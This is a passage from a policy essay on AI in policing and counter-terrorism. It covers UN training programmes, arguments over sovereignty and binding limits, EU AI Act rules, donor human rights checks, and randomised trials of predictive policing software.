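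UNOCT said that CT TECH+ had trained more than 300 people, compared with the 236 officers in the EU programme's own count. Adam Alkali of Nigeria's National Counter Terrorism Centre reported that 24 investigators from nine Nigerian agencies had taken courses, and that the centre had put recommendations from a 2025 review of police capabilities into its plan for 2025 to 2030. These results are measurable, as he said, but they concern courses and plans. He gave no figure for attacks prevented or cases solved.

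Vasava's account is more informative about the effect on a force. He said AI-POL had left him "hooked" on learning about AI and that he had since championed AI projects at the CBI. He praised the National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID), a data-fusion platform that links more than 20 sets of records, including banking, telecoms, immigration and travel. The CBI uses it with facial recognition, and Vasava credited it with solving difficult cases and catching many fugitives. He warned of biased algorithms but did not mention who outside the police reviews searches of the grid. This is only one officer's testimony, but it suggests that the project succeeds in encouraging adoption.

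UNOCT does some work on outside checks through a separate programme for parliaments. It first taught its course on legislating for and overseeing the use of AI against terrorism in Jordan in November 2025, and then to the parliamentary assembly of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in February 2026. The course is a sensible addition, but legislators who take it still need the power to summon a police chief and see police files.

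### Results that officials count themselves

At the summit, the Dominican Republic's interior minister said the national homicide rate had fallen by 44 per cent over the last few years, to 6.9 per 100,000 people. The minister gave much of the credit to a platform that connects the police in real time with prosecutors, migration, customs and drug control. The country also has about 7,000 cameras with AI software that locates emergencies and sends the nearest patrol.

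Homicide is a better measure than arrests, since police can make more arrests without making anyone safer. However, the government counted the homicides itself, and the minister did not say when the fall began or whether the rate includes people killed by police. The country was also reforming its police and training new officers during the same period, so the cameras may account for much of the fall or none of it. The minister cited no study comparing districts that received cameras early with similar districts that received them late, which would help separate the effects.

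INTERPOL's example is a database of child abuse images that investigators in many countries share. Philippe said it had helped to identify more than 64,000 victims. That figure is INTERPOL's own and covers the whole database, including matches that people made by eye. AI now compares the images faster, but Philippe did not say how many of the children investigators would have missed without it. Even so, this is stronger evidence for capacity than the Dominican figures, because each success is an identified child and investigators can check a suggested match before acting on it.

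### Who sets the rules

Governments that put capacity first usually also argue that each state should write its own rules. India made this argument most directly when the General Assembly reviewed the UN's counter-terrorism strategy on 1 July 2026. India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, said in a speech that countries of the Global South need help in specific areas and that "imposition of frameworks on them must be avoided" (Parvathaneni, 2026, in *Adoption of the Ninth Review of the United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*). He accepted that states must uphold human rights, but said that the right to life is the first of these and that terrorism is the most direct assault on it.

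The sovereignty argument has some force. Rules written in Brussels may assume regulators and laboratories that a poorer state does not have, and foreign officials do not live with the consequences of an attack. Security Council members had already divided in September 2025 over whether to govern AI centrally or through national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. But sovereignty is an argument only against foreign control. In practice, "national ownership" can mean control by the interior ministry. National judges and parliaments are as much a part of the state as the police, so objecting to outside frameworks gives a government no reason to refuse domestic ones.

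At the New York event, Parvathaneni also called it "unfortunate" that negotiators could not settle the language on AI, and he told the Assembly that they had found no "acceptable landing point" on new technology. The final text is the 2023 resolution with two paragraphs on COVID-19 removed, according to Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (2026), so it adds nothing on AI. The vote was 140 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. Japan abstained by mistake, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* records.

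The UN General Assembly's 2023 text mentions AI by name only as something terrorists might use, and asks states to consider measures against that. The next paragraph asks UNOCT and its partners to build states' capacity, "upon their request", to deal with the challenges and opportunities of new technologies, "including the human rights aspects". Elsewhere, the text requires states to respect human rights when they fight terrorism, but it sets no specific conditions on police use of AI and does not make help depend on a warrant law or a regulator. The capacity-first governments did not get the new wording they wanted, but the existing mandate suits them fairly well.

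People who followed the talks blame a late start, polarisation and a rival American draft more than any single dispute over AI. Ben Saul, the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, writes in *A House Divided* (2026) that the United States proposed removing references to privacy and surveillance while keeping, and in places expanding, provisions on AI, biometrics and watchlists. He adds that the American draft won little support. Resistance to limits is therefore not confined to states with weak courts.

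### Lacking the means, or refusing scrutiny

It is hard to tell from speeches alone whether a government wants safeguards but cannot afford them, or would rather not have them. Nearly every speaker endorsed human rights. The Philippines went further than most, telling the summit that police in UN missions should use new technology only with published guidelines and independent audits. Nigeria's Alkali said strong governance must match investment. According to KT Press' *Police Chief Tells U.N. AI Must Support, Not Replace Human Judgment* (2026), Rwanda's police chief, Felix Namuhoranye, called for governance frameworks, data protection and training in the use of AI at crime scenes, and wanted police to work closely with forensic experts and technology developers. In that account he did not mention judges, defence lawyers or an independent regulator, any of whom might contest the evidence.

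Other governments left themselves room to follow domestic law. According to the United Nations transcript, Egypt told the Assembly that UN action on documents which states had not negotiated would depend on domestic law, and Iran entered a reservation against anything in the resolution inconsistent with its own laws. Egypt also complained that other delegations had rejected proposals from Islamic countries for predictable funding to help developing countries cope with new technology. One state can therefore want both legal freedom and more funding.

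A donor could learn more about a government's motives from its response to an offer than from its speeches. The donor could offer to pay for both phone analysis software and a data protection inspector with the right to enter police buildings. A government that merely lacks money would have good reason to accept both. One that wants the software but refuses the inspector has shown that it objects to oversight.

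### The reply: capacity for whom?

Japan's ambassador for counter-terrorism cooperation told the New York event that the decisive question is "who uses it and for what purpose". Critics of the capacity-first view would agree. Saul said from the floor that earlier counter-terrorism technology had brought new waves of abuse, often against journalists, human rights defenders and political opponents, and that there was good reason to expect the same from AI without effective regulation. Terrorism has no agreed international definition, so a government can call its opponents terrorists and officially use the new tools against them.

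The shortage of officers is the best argument for automation, but it also limits abuse. Following one person day and night takes a team, so a small force can follow only a few people. Searchable cameras and linked databases remove much of that limit. In a country with active courts, other limits remain. Where oversight is weak, the number of officers needed for surveillance may have been one of the few things protecting an opposition party, and cheap AI reduces that number for whoever is in power.

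Governments can argue that people also die while a state waits for perfect institutions, and that judges cannot work safely in a city run by gangs. This argument is a serious one for Haiti, whose police chief asked the summit for ships and equipment to intercept drug traffickers. But it supports providing ships better than it supports face searches of a whole population, and it does not explain why oversight should wait. Once a system is running, the officials who benefit from it usually have a say in whether anyone may inspect it. A government that intends to add a regulator later could pass the law before it switches the system on.

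## The case for binding limits: bans, legal conditions and checks on funders

Many human rights organisations want to make it compulsory to have the law and the regulator in place before any software arrives. Some would ban certain police uses of AI outright, or suspend them until independent courts can control them. Others accept police AI but want binding duties on the companies that make and sell it and on the donors that pay for it.

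### The argument for bans and moratoria

The case for bans starts from three premises about tools such as live facial recognition and person-based prediction. These tools are covert, so people cannot challenge a scan or score they never hear about. They reach everyone, because a camera compares every face that passes, whereas police usually need a reason to suspect someone before searching a house. And nobody can fully undo the harm of a mistaken arrest, because a court can order release and compensation but cannot give back months spent in a cell.

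The argument for a ban also needs a fourth premise, that no outside body will catch the mistakes in time. A country with active judges could require police to notify the people they scan, or limit each scan to a short watchlist that a judge has approved. Where oversight is weak, neither safeguard is likely to work, so a ban looks more attractive.

Some of these premises are stronger than others. The claim of covertness fits scoring software better than cameras, since police can put up a sign next to a camera van. Live scanning reaches everyone in view, but a search for one suspect's face is narrower, even though the database may include people nobody suspects. Wrongful arrests also happen without AI, because witnesses pick out the wrong person too. But AI makes it easier to identify people, so police can do it far more often.

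Amnesty International draws the strictest conclusion in *EU*, its statement on the AI Act. It cites its research in New York City, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories and argues that "no safeguards can prevent" the harm that facial recognition does. New York has active courts and a free press, so if Amnesty is right about New York, better courts in Nigeria or Kazakhstan would not make the technology acceptable there either. But case studies can only show that particular safeguards failed, not that every safeguard would fail. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch were also among the groups behind a June 2021 open letter that called for a ban on facial recognition wherever it enables mass or discriminatory surveillance.

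The UN human rights office took a more conditional position in September 2021. It called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist, and a ban on those that cannot comply with human rights law. For remote biometric recognition in public places, such as live face scanning, it wanted the moratorium to last at least until the authorities could show that they met privacy standards and that the systems had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. Ben Saul's warning in New York that AI will bring new abuse without effective regulation is closer to this position than to Amnesty's.

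A moratorium suits a government that lacks safeguards but means to build them, because it can be lifted once they are in place. Deciding when that has happened is difficult, and if the interior ministry judges whether the police have met the conditions, the moratorium could end within a week.

### INCLO's rules for facial recognition

INCLO (2025), a network of civil liberties organisations, published 18 principles on police facial recognition that combine a ban with conditions. Under these principles, police may not run the software on live or recorded video. They may not use it to identify protesters, journalists' sources or people near a polling station, or to predict what someone will do. A judge must first approve any other search, such as comparing a photograph with a database. In urgent cases, a senior officer independent of the investigation may approve the search instead, but police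 must still ask a judge within 48 hours.

Police may not question or arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or only on a match and a witness who picks the same person from a line-up. The software returns people who look like the suspect, so a witness who chooses one of them may be reacting to the same resemblance, and the two pieces of evidence are not independent. If police charge someone, the defence should receive the full list of candidates with their scores, every edited version of the image, and the software's source code. Police must also tell anyone they have misidentified as soon as possible after discovering the mistake.

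INCLO differs most from the Toolkit on supervision. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend an advisory committee inside the police agency. INCLO wants a statutory body, independent of the executive, in place before any force deploys facial recognition. That body would have immediate access to information and could order the police to decommission a system. The police would also have to publish their impact assessments before deployment.

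Probably few rich countries meet all 18 principles today. A poorer state that wanted to comply could not tell from the list which safeguard to build first. The independent body seems the natural choice, since most of the other rules depend on someone checking them.

### What the EU AI Act forbids police to do

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines bans and conditions in one law. Its requirements grow stricter as the risk rises, and it prohibits practices whose risk the EU considers unacceptable (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*).

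One banned use is AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" narrows the ban a good deal. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and a supplier could argue that a score combining such facts with a profile is lawful. The ban also covers only predictions about individuals, so it generally does not apply to predictions about where crime will happen.

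The limits on police use of live facial recognition in public places have exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions bind the police, must approve each use, though in an emergency police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The force must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. The conditions for searching stored images are looser.

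These rules would lead to different results at the invented march against fuel prices. Of the 600 people on the watchlist, 40 were wanted on warrants, and police had detained the other 560 at earlier protests. Under the AI Act, police could scan for those of the 40 whose alleged offences are on the Act's list, with a judge's approval. They could not scan for the 560 merely because of their past protests. Under INCLO's principles, they could not scan the march at all. Under the Toolkit, whether they could scan depended on whose risk score went into the file.

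If a state with weak oversight copied the Act, a ministry could use the terrorism exception to put many of the 560 back on the watchlist by calling them terrorists.

The Act also does not cover AI used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Meanwhile, European security agencies are adopting more AI. According to Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Europol is upgrading its facial recognition, and the border agency Frontex is deploying new surveillance tools at the EU's borders and beyond.

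### The delay of 2026

Besides its bans, the Act classes much other police AI as "high-risk". Suppliers of these systems must test their data for bias, keep logs and make human supervision possible. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, before they had begun. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the old and new dates. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital rights and human rights groups, gives the separate deadline for public authorities.

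| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on crime prediction and live facial recognition | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including police systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for systems already supplied to public authorities by then | 2 August 2030 |

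In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU lawmakers say that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance harder than they had expected. EDRi and its partners reply that the EU should have provided guidance and money for regulators instead of reopening the law. They also warn that companies now have a reason to sell quickly, because systems already on the market at the deadline may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them. A police force that bought a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without the safeguards those duties require.

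### Selling abroad what is illegal at home

The AI Act covers systems placed on the EU market or used in the EU. It does not stop an EU company from selling a banned system to a police force outside the EU, as EDRi and other groups pointed out in a statement on the Act and migration. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* calls this a "flagrant double-standard", since the EU would judge a tool too dangerous for its own residents but let its companies profit from it abroad. The 2026 amendments did not change this.

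EU export controls close part of this gap. Under a 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, exporters need a licence for listed items, including certain phone-interception equipment and software for breaking into devices. They also need one for unlisted surveillance technology if a national authority tells them the buyer may intend it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters whose own checks reveal such a purpose must report it to the authority.

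Unlike a general ban on exports, these controls require a decision about each buyer. But the rule for unlisted technology applies to products specially designed for covert surveillance, so a company that sells a data-fusion platform or general face-matching software can argue that its product has many ordinary purposes. National authorities decide on the licences, and a cautious one may refuse a sale that another would allow. Because the rules are written for goods, software and technology, a training course on searching public sources would ordinarily fall outside them.

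### A treaty and a UN policy

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The treaty covers public authorities, including the police. States that join must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, give affected people a way to complain, and set up independent oversight. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses.

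The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. None of the 13 states in AI-POL and CT TECH+ was among its first ten signatories. States also do not have to apply its terms to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Police who deal with terrorism or organise surveillance of the opposition can often claim to be protecting national security, so the treaty may be weakest where the risk of abuse is greatest.

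The UN's Human Rights Due Diligence Policy of 2011 already sets conditions on the UN's own aid. Before a UN body supports a security force outside the UN, including through training or advice, it must assess the risk that the force will commit grave violations. If there are substantial grounds to believe that the risk is real and the authorities do nothing to remove it, the UN must withhold the support. If violations come to light later, the UN body must raise them with the authorities and, if that fails, suspend its support.

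The policy is stricter than anything in the Toolkit because it allows the provider of support to refuse. But its definition of grave violations concentrates on acts such as killings, torture, enforced disappearances and rape, along with repeated violations on a significant scale. A police force that tracks opposition politicians without physically harming them might pass, unless the assessor decides that the surveillance amounts to repeated violations on that scale.

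The policy also exempts training in human rights law and help with laws and policies that promote compliance with it. Much of UNICRI's work on the Toolkit could reasonably fall under this exemption, but a course in darknet investigations would be harder to fit. INTERPOL is not a UN body, so the policy does not bind it directly.

In *Artificial Intelligence In Law Enforcement And Criminal Justice System*, Picolo, Wash and colleagues say governments should first ask whether a technology is necessary, and should involve in that decision the communities that police watch most closely. None of the funders' rules described here gives those communities a vote in the decision.

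### The Ombudsman and the Africa fund

The EU's Emergency Trust Fund for Africa is the best-documented test of whether funders check what their help may be used for. The EU created the fund in 2015 to address instability and irregular migration, and it worked in 26 countries. Some of its projects supplied border surveillance equipment and biometric databases for identity documents.

In October 2021 Privacy International, Access Now and four other organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, they wanted her to confirm that EU bodies must assess human rights risks before transferring surveillance capabilities, and to find maladministration where they had not.

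Niger was one of their main examples. During a crackdown on activists, its authorities received surveillance drones, cameras and software, a wiretapping centre, and a device that imitates a phone mast to identify nearby mobile phones. The complainants argued that Niger's surveillance law lacked essential safeguards. Another project gave the Libyan authorities patrol boats and satellite communication equipment, despite allegations about the Libyan coast guard's treatment of migrants. Much of this equipment was not AI, but a donor faces the same question when it pays for AI training.

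The Commission replied that no rule obliged it to carry out a human rights impact assessment. Its experts reviewed each project plan, a committee of donors approved it, and the Commission could suspend funding if abuses occurred. Before the complaint, it had also told one of the complainants that it could not require partner countries to adopt laws that met EU standards before it delivered software for a database. The fund also had no mandate to monitor what a country did with its tools after a project ended. The Commission considered national governments mainly responsible for human rights.

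Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, judged these measures insufficient in her *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, issued on 28 November 2022. She examined whether the Commission had properly informed itself of the risks, not whether the EU should have transferred the equipment. Her team reviewed 20 projects. Only three of the plans identified a concrete human rights risk and proposed measures against it. In another, the proposed measure was simply "assessing human rights risks".

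Approval was also fast. Committee members could have as little as five working days to study a plan, and she found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned. She considered suspension a poor safeguard because it comes after the harm. It also appeared unavailable for transfers of technology or skills, presumably because a donor cannot easily take back what it has delivered or taught.

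The European Ombudsman's remedy was much milder than her criticism. She found "shortcomings" rather than the maladministration the complainants had alleged, and made a non-binding suggestion that plans for future trust funds include a distinct human rights impact assessment with measures to reduce the risks. Her *Report on the inspection of documents* (2022) adds that the 13 plans the Commission had shared with her staff for inspection were all public, so members of the European Parliament could have noticed the missing analysis themselves.

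### What the Commission changed

The European Commission (2023) replied to the suggestion in April. The next year the European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's audit body, examined 16 of the fund's projects and found that the Commission's human rights checks were still not comprehensive. Five of the project plans involved border management or security work in very unstable areas, and two of these listed no human rights risks. Only one of 58 reports by staff who had visited projects recorded a check that the project was doing no harm.

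Some reports of abuse also failed to reach headquarters. In a confidential survey, ten programme officers told the auditors that they had reported allegations of human rights violations to colleagues, but headquarters had a record of one. In Libya, the auditors saw clear signs of a situation in which the Commission had said it would suspend activities. The Commission did not suspend any, because it considered continued support necessary to save lives and ease migrants' suffering.

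Some evidence is more favourable. Consultants who had checked projects for human rights problems since 2020 found none in 121 of 130. But the fund also paid for boreholes, job training and help for returning migrants, so the overall figure is weak evidence about surveillance equipment. The audit does show how thin the original checks were, but because the Commission had approved the projects before the Ombudsman's decision, it cannot show whether her suggestion improved later checks.

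*EU auditors’ critique of migration fund for Africa* (Apelblat, 2024) reports that the European Commission accepted all the auditors' recommendations. By the end of 2025, it was to assess the human rights risk of each project systematically, write down how staff should report allegations, and record its reasons for continuing or suspending support. In a reply about the EU's agreement with Tunisia, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was preparing guidance on human rights in migration programmes and would introduce a formal complaints procedure. These changes are useful, but the Commission attributed them to the auditors, and the guidance concerns migration, not police technology.

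In the same reply, the Commission refused to publish a summary of its risk assessment for Tunisia and kept confidential its partners' progress reports, which cover human rights where relevant. Getting documents on request can also be slow. In January 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in a 17-month delay over papers about an EU-funded biometric identity project in Africa, according to Brussels Signal's *EU Ombudsman slams EC for maladministration* (2025).

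Two related inquiries also had modest results. In November 2023 the Ombudsman closed a case about the EU's diplomatic service with suggestions, including that the service assess the human rights effects of an activity at every stage. The European Ombudsman (2023) had written to the director of Frontex about the agency's surveillance support. She closed that case in December 2023, finding no grounds for further inquiries.

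### What is public about AI-POL and CT TECH+

AI-POL and CT TECH+ are also EU-funded. Their public project descriptions give little information about which police units take part, what record of abuse those units have, what law governs the tools, or what would make the EU stop funding.

On its CT TECH+ page, the EU Global Threats programme commits the project to human rights and the rule of law. It also describes workshops that compare police readiness with "policy, legal, and institutional" requirements. These could reveal that a country has no law on face searches, for example. But the page lists no human rights impact assessment, vetting of trainees or conditions for suspension. Officers have meanwhile practised their new skills outside the classroom, in an operation called SHAMS II.

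The EU and UNICRI describe AI-POL's activities and expected results, but UNICRI has kept the finding on Nigeria's readiness confidential. Even if it were public, a readiness assessment would be a poor substitute for due diligence, because it looks at whether a force is able to adopt AI responsibly. Due diligence would also cover how the force has treated protesters and detainees, and whether new skills could make that treatment worse.

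Internal checks may well exist, because the UN's due diligence policy covers both UNOCT and UNICRI. Donors and the UN have reasons to keep such checks confidential, such as protecting people who report abuse and keeping the police's cooperation. Publishing a short summary of the main risks and the conditions for stopping support would not endanger anyone, and it would let people in the recipient countries point out what the assessors had missed.

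### Objections to binding limits

Sceptics say that bans go unenforced, and Europe's record gives them some support. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), nobody had reported a formal enforcement action under the Act's bans by April 2026, fourteen months after they took effect. The wiki adds that national authorities' powers to check and fine would not begin until August 2026, so the lack of action is little evidence of how they will use them. A longer-lasting problem is that each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. European governments may therefore spare their police from fines, and a ban is likely to be weaker still in a country with weak oversight.

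Defenders of bans can reply that a ban is easier to check than a condition. A journalist who sees a face-scanning van at a march knows the police have broken a ban. The journalist would need the watchlist and the grounds for each entry to discover that the police had broken a proportionality rule. This argument applies to visible cameras but not to software on a police server.

Institutions in the donor's country can enforce limits on sellers and funders without help from a court in the recipient country. The European Parliament can ask why the Commission financed a project, and a licensing office can refuse an export. This makes duties on funders more practical than domestic bans in states where police face few checks. However, these duties do not cover systems that the police buy with their own money from a supplier under no such duty.

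The next objection is that conditions drive partners away, and that police will then learn from someone with fewer scruples. A later section covers the evidence on how often another supplier steps in. But conditions can apply to only part of a project. The auditors found one Africa fund contract that made the delivery of equipment depend on respect for human rights. The Commission added this clause after the project had started, so the clause did not cover equipment already handed over. The Commission also did not use the clause systematically in other security projects. If it had done so from the beginning, it would now know how many partners refuse.

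A donor that withdraws also loses whatever influence it had. That loss is serious if the donor was using its influence, for example to get a regulator into police buildings, but much smaller if, as in the Africa fund, it kept no proper record of allegations and continued its support when one of its own grounds for suspension appeared to have been met.

Investigators have the most concrete complaint, since some bans would take away useful tools. INCLO's rule against any use of facial recognition on video would prevent police from scanning a station for a kidnapped child, which the AI Act allows with a judge's approval. Read literally, it would also stop them from running face searches on a seized video of child abuse to identify the victim. A narrow exception would solve this. The EU's new ban on AI that generates child abuse material, for example, has an exception for authorities who lawfully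 generate it to investigate crime.

Exceptions are risky in states with weak oversight, because someone has to check that the police are really looking for a child. Searching seized files for victims is the easier case, because it starts from evidence of a crime and doesn't require scanning a crowd. Live scanning for missing children requires the cameras, software and watchlist to be ready in advance, and an officer can then add another face in seconds.

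## Whether predictive policing reduces crime, and what it costs

The Toolkit gives police guidance on making predictive policing safer, while many campaigners want governments to ban it. They disagree partly over whether it works. A poor state would lose something by refusing forecasts that prevent many burglaries, but if they prevent few, it would be risking abuse for little benefit. Most of the careful tests took place in the United States and Europe, where outsiders could examine the results.

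### How place-based forecasts work

The best-known place-based system is PredPol, an American product that its maker later renamed Geolitica. Its mathematics comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others more likely for a while. Burglaries follow a similar pattern, because burglars often return to streets they know. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe a version that divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and calculates an expected crime rate for each:

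λ = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

The background rate, μ, depends on how much crime police recorded in the box over the past year. The software then adds a term for each earlier crime in the box. In each term, t is the number of days since that crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how fast the effect fades.

Suppose a box normally has one burglary every 50 days (μ = 0.02 a day), with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. Just after a burglary, the expected rate doubles to 0.04 a day, then falls to about 0.03 after a week and almost back to normal after a month. Every morning the software recalculates the rates and maps the 20 highest-ranked boxes for each shift. Officers visit these boxes when they have no calls to answer.

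Forecasts can prevent crime only if police act on them, so any fall in crime may come from better forecasts, extra patrols or both. The evidence for patrols is fairly strong. A research review found that 80 per cent of police operations concentrated on crime hot spots had noticeably reduced crime or disorder, as Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues note in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020), though many of those operations used far more officers than an ordinary force can spare. Police have mapped hot spots for decades without AI, so to show that prediction software is worth buying, a trial has to compare it with an ordinary map while keeping the patrols the same.

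### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues first tested accuracy by measuring the share of targeted crimes that fell inside the forecast boxes. In Kent, in south-east England, the software and a police analyst each chose boxes on 58 days in early 2013, and officers did not patrol either set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers compared forecasts on days when officers were not using them.

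| Area | Software | Analyst | Boxes placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software was clearly better than the analysts at predicting where crime would happen, but it missed at least nine crimes in ten in every area. The boxes covered only about 0.1 per cent of the land in the Kent districts and 1.3 per cent in Southwest, so they were very unlikely to include most crime.

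The software's advantage may come less from tracking recent crimes than from using a year of data. The Los Angeles analysts mostly followed the past week's crimes, and only 27 per cent of their boxes stayed the same the next day. The software repeated 97 per cent of its boxes the next day and 62 per cent a month later. It often sent officers back to the same high-crime blocks, which a simple map of the past year's crime might also have done. The field trials did not include such a map.

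Los Angeles also tested whether the forecasts prevented burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Over 510 test days in three divisions, between November 2011 and January 2013, a random draw decided whether officers received the software's boxes or an analyst's. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew which they had.

Mohler and colleagues calculated the usually quoted 7.4 per cent fall in crime against an estimate of crime with no patrols in the boxes marked for patrol. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, instead describes it as a fall compared with patrols that used analysts' maps. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* repeats the figure for Latin American readers. On days when software chose the boxes, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in them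 went with about one crime fewer. At the average amount of patrol, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of an expected 58. On days when analysts chose the boxes, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

The random draw decided which map officers received but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went when they had free time, which was probably scarcest on days with a lot of crime, so high crime may have reduced patrols as well as patrols reducing crime. The comparison between software and analysts is also weak. The difference between their estimated effects is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, with a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be chance.

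Daily crime counts, which do not depend on patrol minutes, were almost the same on software days and analyst days. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the daily average was about 2 per cent lower on software days. The trial therefore supports the claim that the software forecasts better than an analyst, but does not establish that it prevents more crime.

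The authors also disclosed an interest in the result. Two of the seven had co-founded PredPol, and three others held its stock. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

RAND, an American research institute, evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that was better designed to isolate the value of prediction. In 2012 Shreveport police matched six districts into pairs and randomly chose one district in each pair to receive forecasts. The forecasts marked blocks with at least a 40 per cent chance of a property crime in the next month. The other three districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols, so the main planned difference was the map.

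RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. With only six districts, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The police also never held the monthly meetings at which commanders were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours officers worked on the project fell by more than 60 per cent over the trial. But the districts with forecasts spent 6 to 10 per cent less than the others, if RAND was right to assume that both groups would otherwise have spent the same.

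For the first four months, property crime in two of the forecast districts was 35 per cent lower than in their comparison districts. The two districts shared a commander, who had assigned a dedicated team to the project. Its officers stopped people for minor offences, checked their records, asked them for information about burglaries and searched those with warrants or serious criminal records. The difference in crime disappeared as the team spent fewer hours on the project. RAND could not establish whether these tactics had reduced crime, but the tactics would be much riskier in a force that nobody supervises. An officer could use a map that labels a block as dangerous to justify stopping people there and, in some countries, demanding bribes.

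In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. One group policed as usual. In another, officers learned at the start of each shift where the software predicted crime. The remaining two groups also had a dedicated car for those areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The software, HunchLab, based its predictions on past crime and facts about each area, including household income, rents, empty houses and the location of bus stops and schools.

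During the three-month property-crime phase in 2015, the areas that marked cars patrolled had 31 per cent less crime than expected, but the numbers were so small that the result is compatible with anything from a 73 per cent fall to a 78 per cent rise. Unmarked cars and briefings produced no meaningful reduction. In a second phase, on violence, crime was somewhat higher in the marked-car and briefing districts, but the numbers were again too small to be conclusive. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "No Effects".

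Ratcliffe and colleagues had no financial stake in the software, although some of them worked for the police. The trial tested ways of patrolling, but no group sent marked cars to hot spots chosen from an ordinary map, so the 31 per cent fall, if real, could have come from the cars alone and not the software. The briefings came closest to giving officers a forecast without extra patrols, and they had no measurable effect.

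The software forecast about twice as well as chance. In the control districts, the predicted blocks and those around them covered about 7 per cent of the land and had 14 per cent of the property crime. But in 40 per cent of shifts, a district had no property crime to predict.

### What Plainfield's forecasts were worth

Police forces that buy such software rarely run trials. In Plainfield, New Jersey, a town of about 54,000 people, the police paid $20,500 for their first year of Geolitica and $15,500 for a one-year extension. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than half a per cent of 23,631 forecasts made between February and December 2018 matched a crime that somebody later reported. The journalists left out the 129 places that officers had visited during the forecast period, because a patrol might have prevented the crime. Plainfield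 officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols.

The half-per-cent figure makes the software look worse than it was. The software issued about 80 forecasts a day for a handful of crime types, in a town with little more than one such crime a day. Even if every crime had matched one forecast, the success rate would have been about 1.4 per cent. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software anticipated, which The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts at 34 out of 336, or 10 per cent. The journalists, who had slightly enlarged the forecast areas in the company's favour, judged this a little better than throwing darts at a map.

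They found little sign that the forecasts affected policing elsewhere. They asked 37 other police departments to name an arrest that had resulted directly from a Geolitica forecast, and none could. Yet the company's website quoted a retired Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. His former department said it did not know how he had reached his conclusions. A ministry that relies on a supplier's testimonials may be relying on claims that the police department involved cannot explain.

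In 2023 the magazine Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which had already bought HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers but did not buy its crime prediction code.

### Milan's robbery software

The strongest evidence that software can help comes from KeyCrime, a system that works differently. Mario Venturi, a police officer in Milan, developed it after noticing that the same people committed many of the city's shop and bank robberies and tended to repeat their methods. The Polizia, one of the city's two police forces, has used it since 2008. After each robbery, officers enter details from victims and security cameras, such as the robbers' build, clothes, weapons and vehicle. The software helps them link the robbery to earlier ones by the same group, then suggests when and where that group may strike next.

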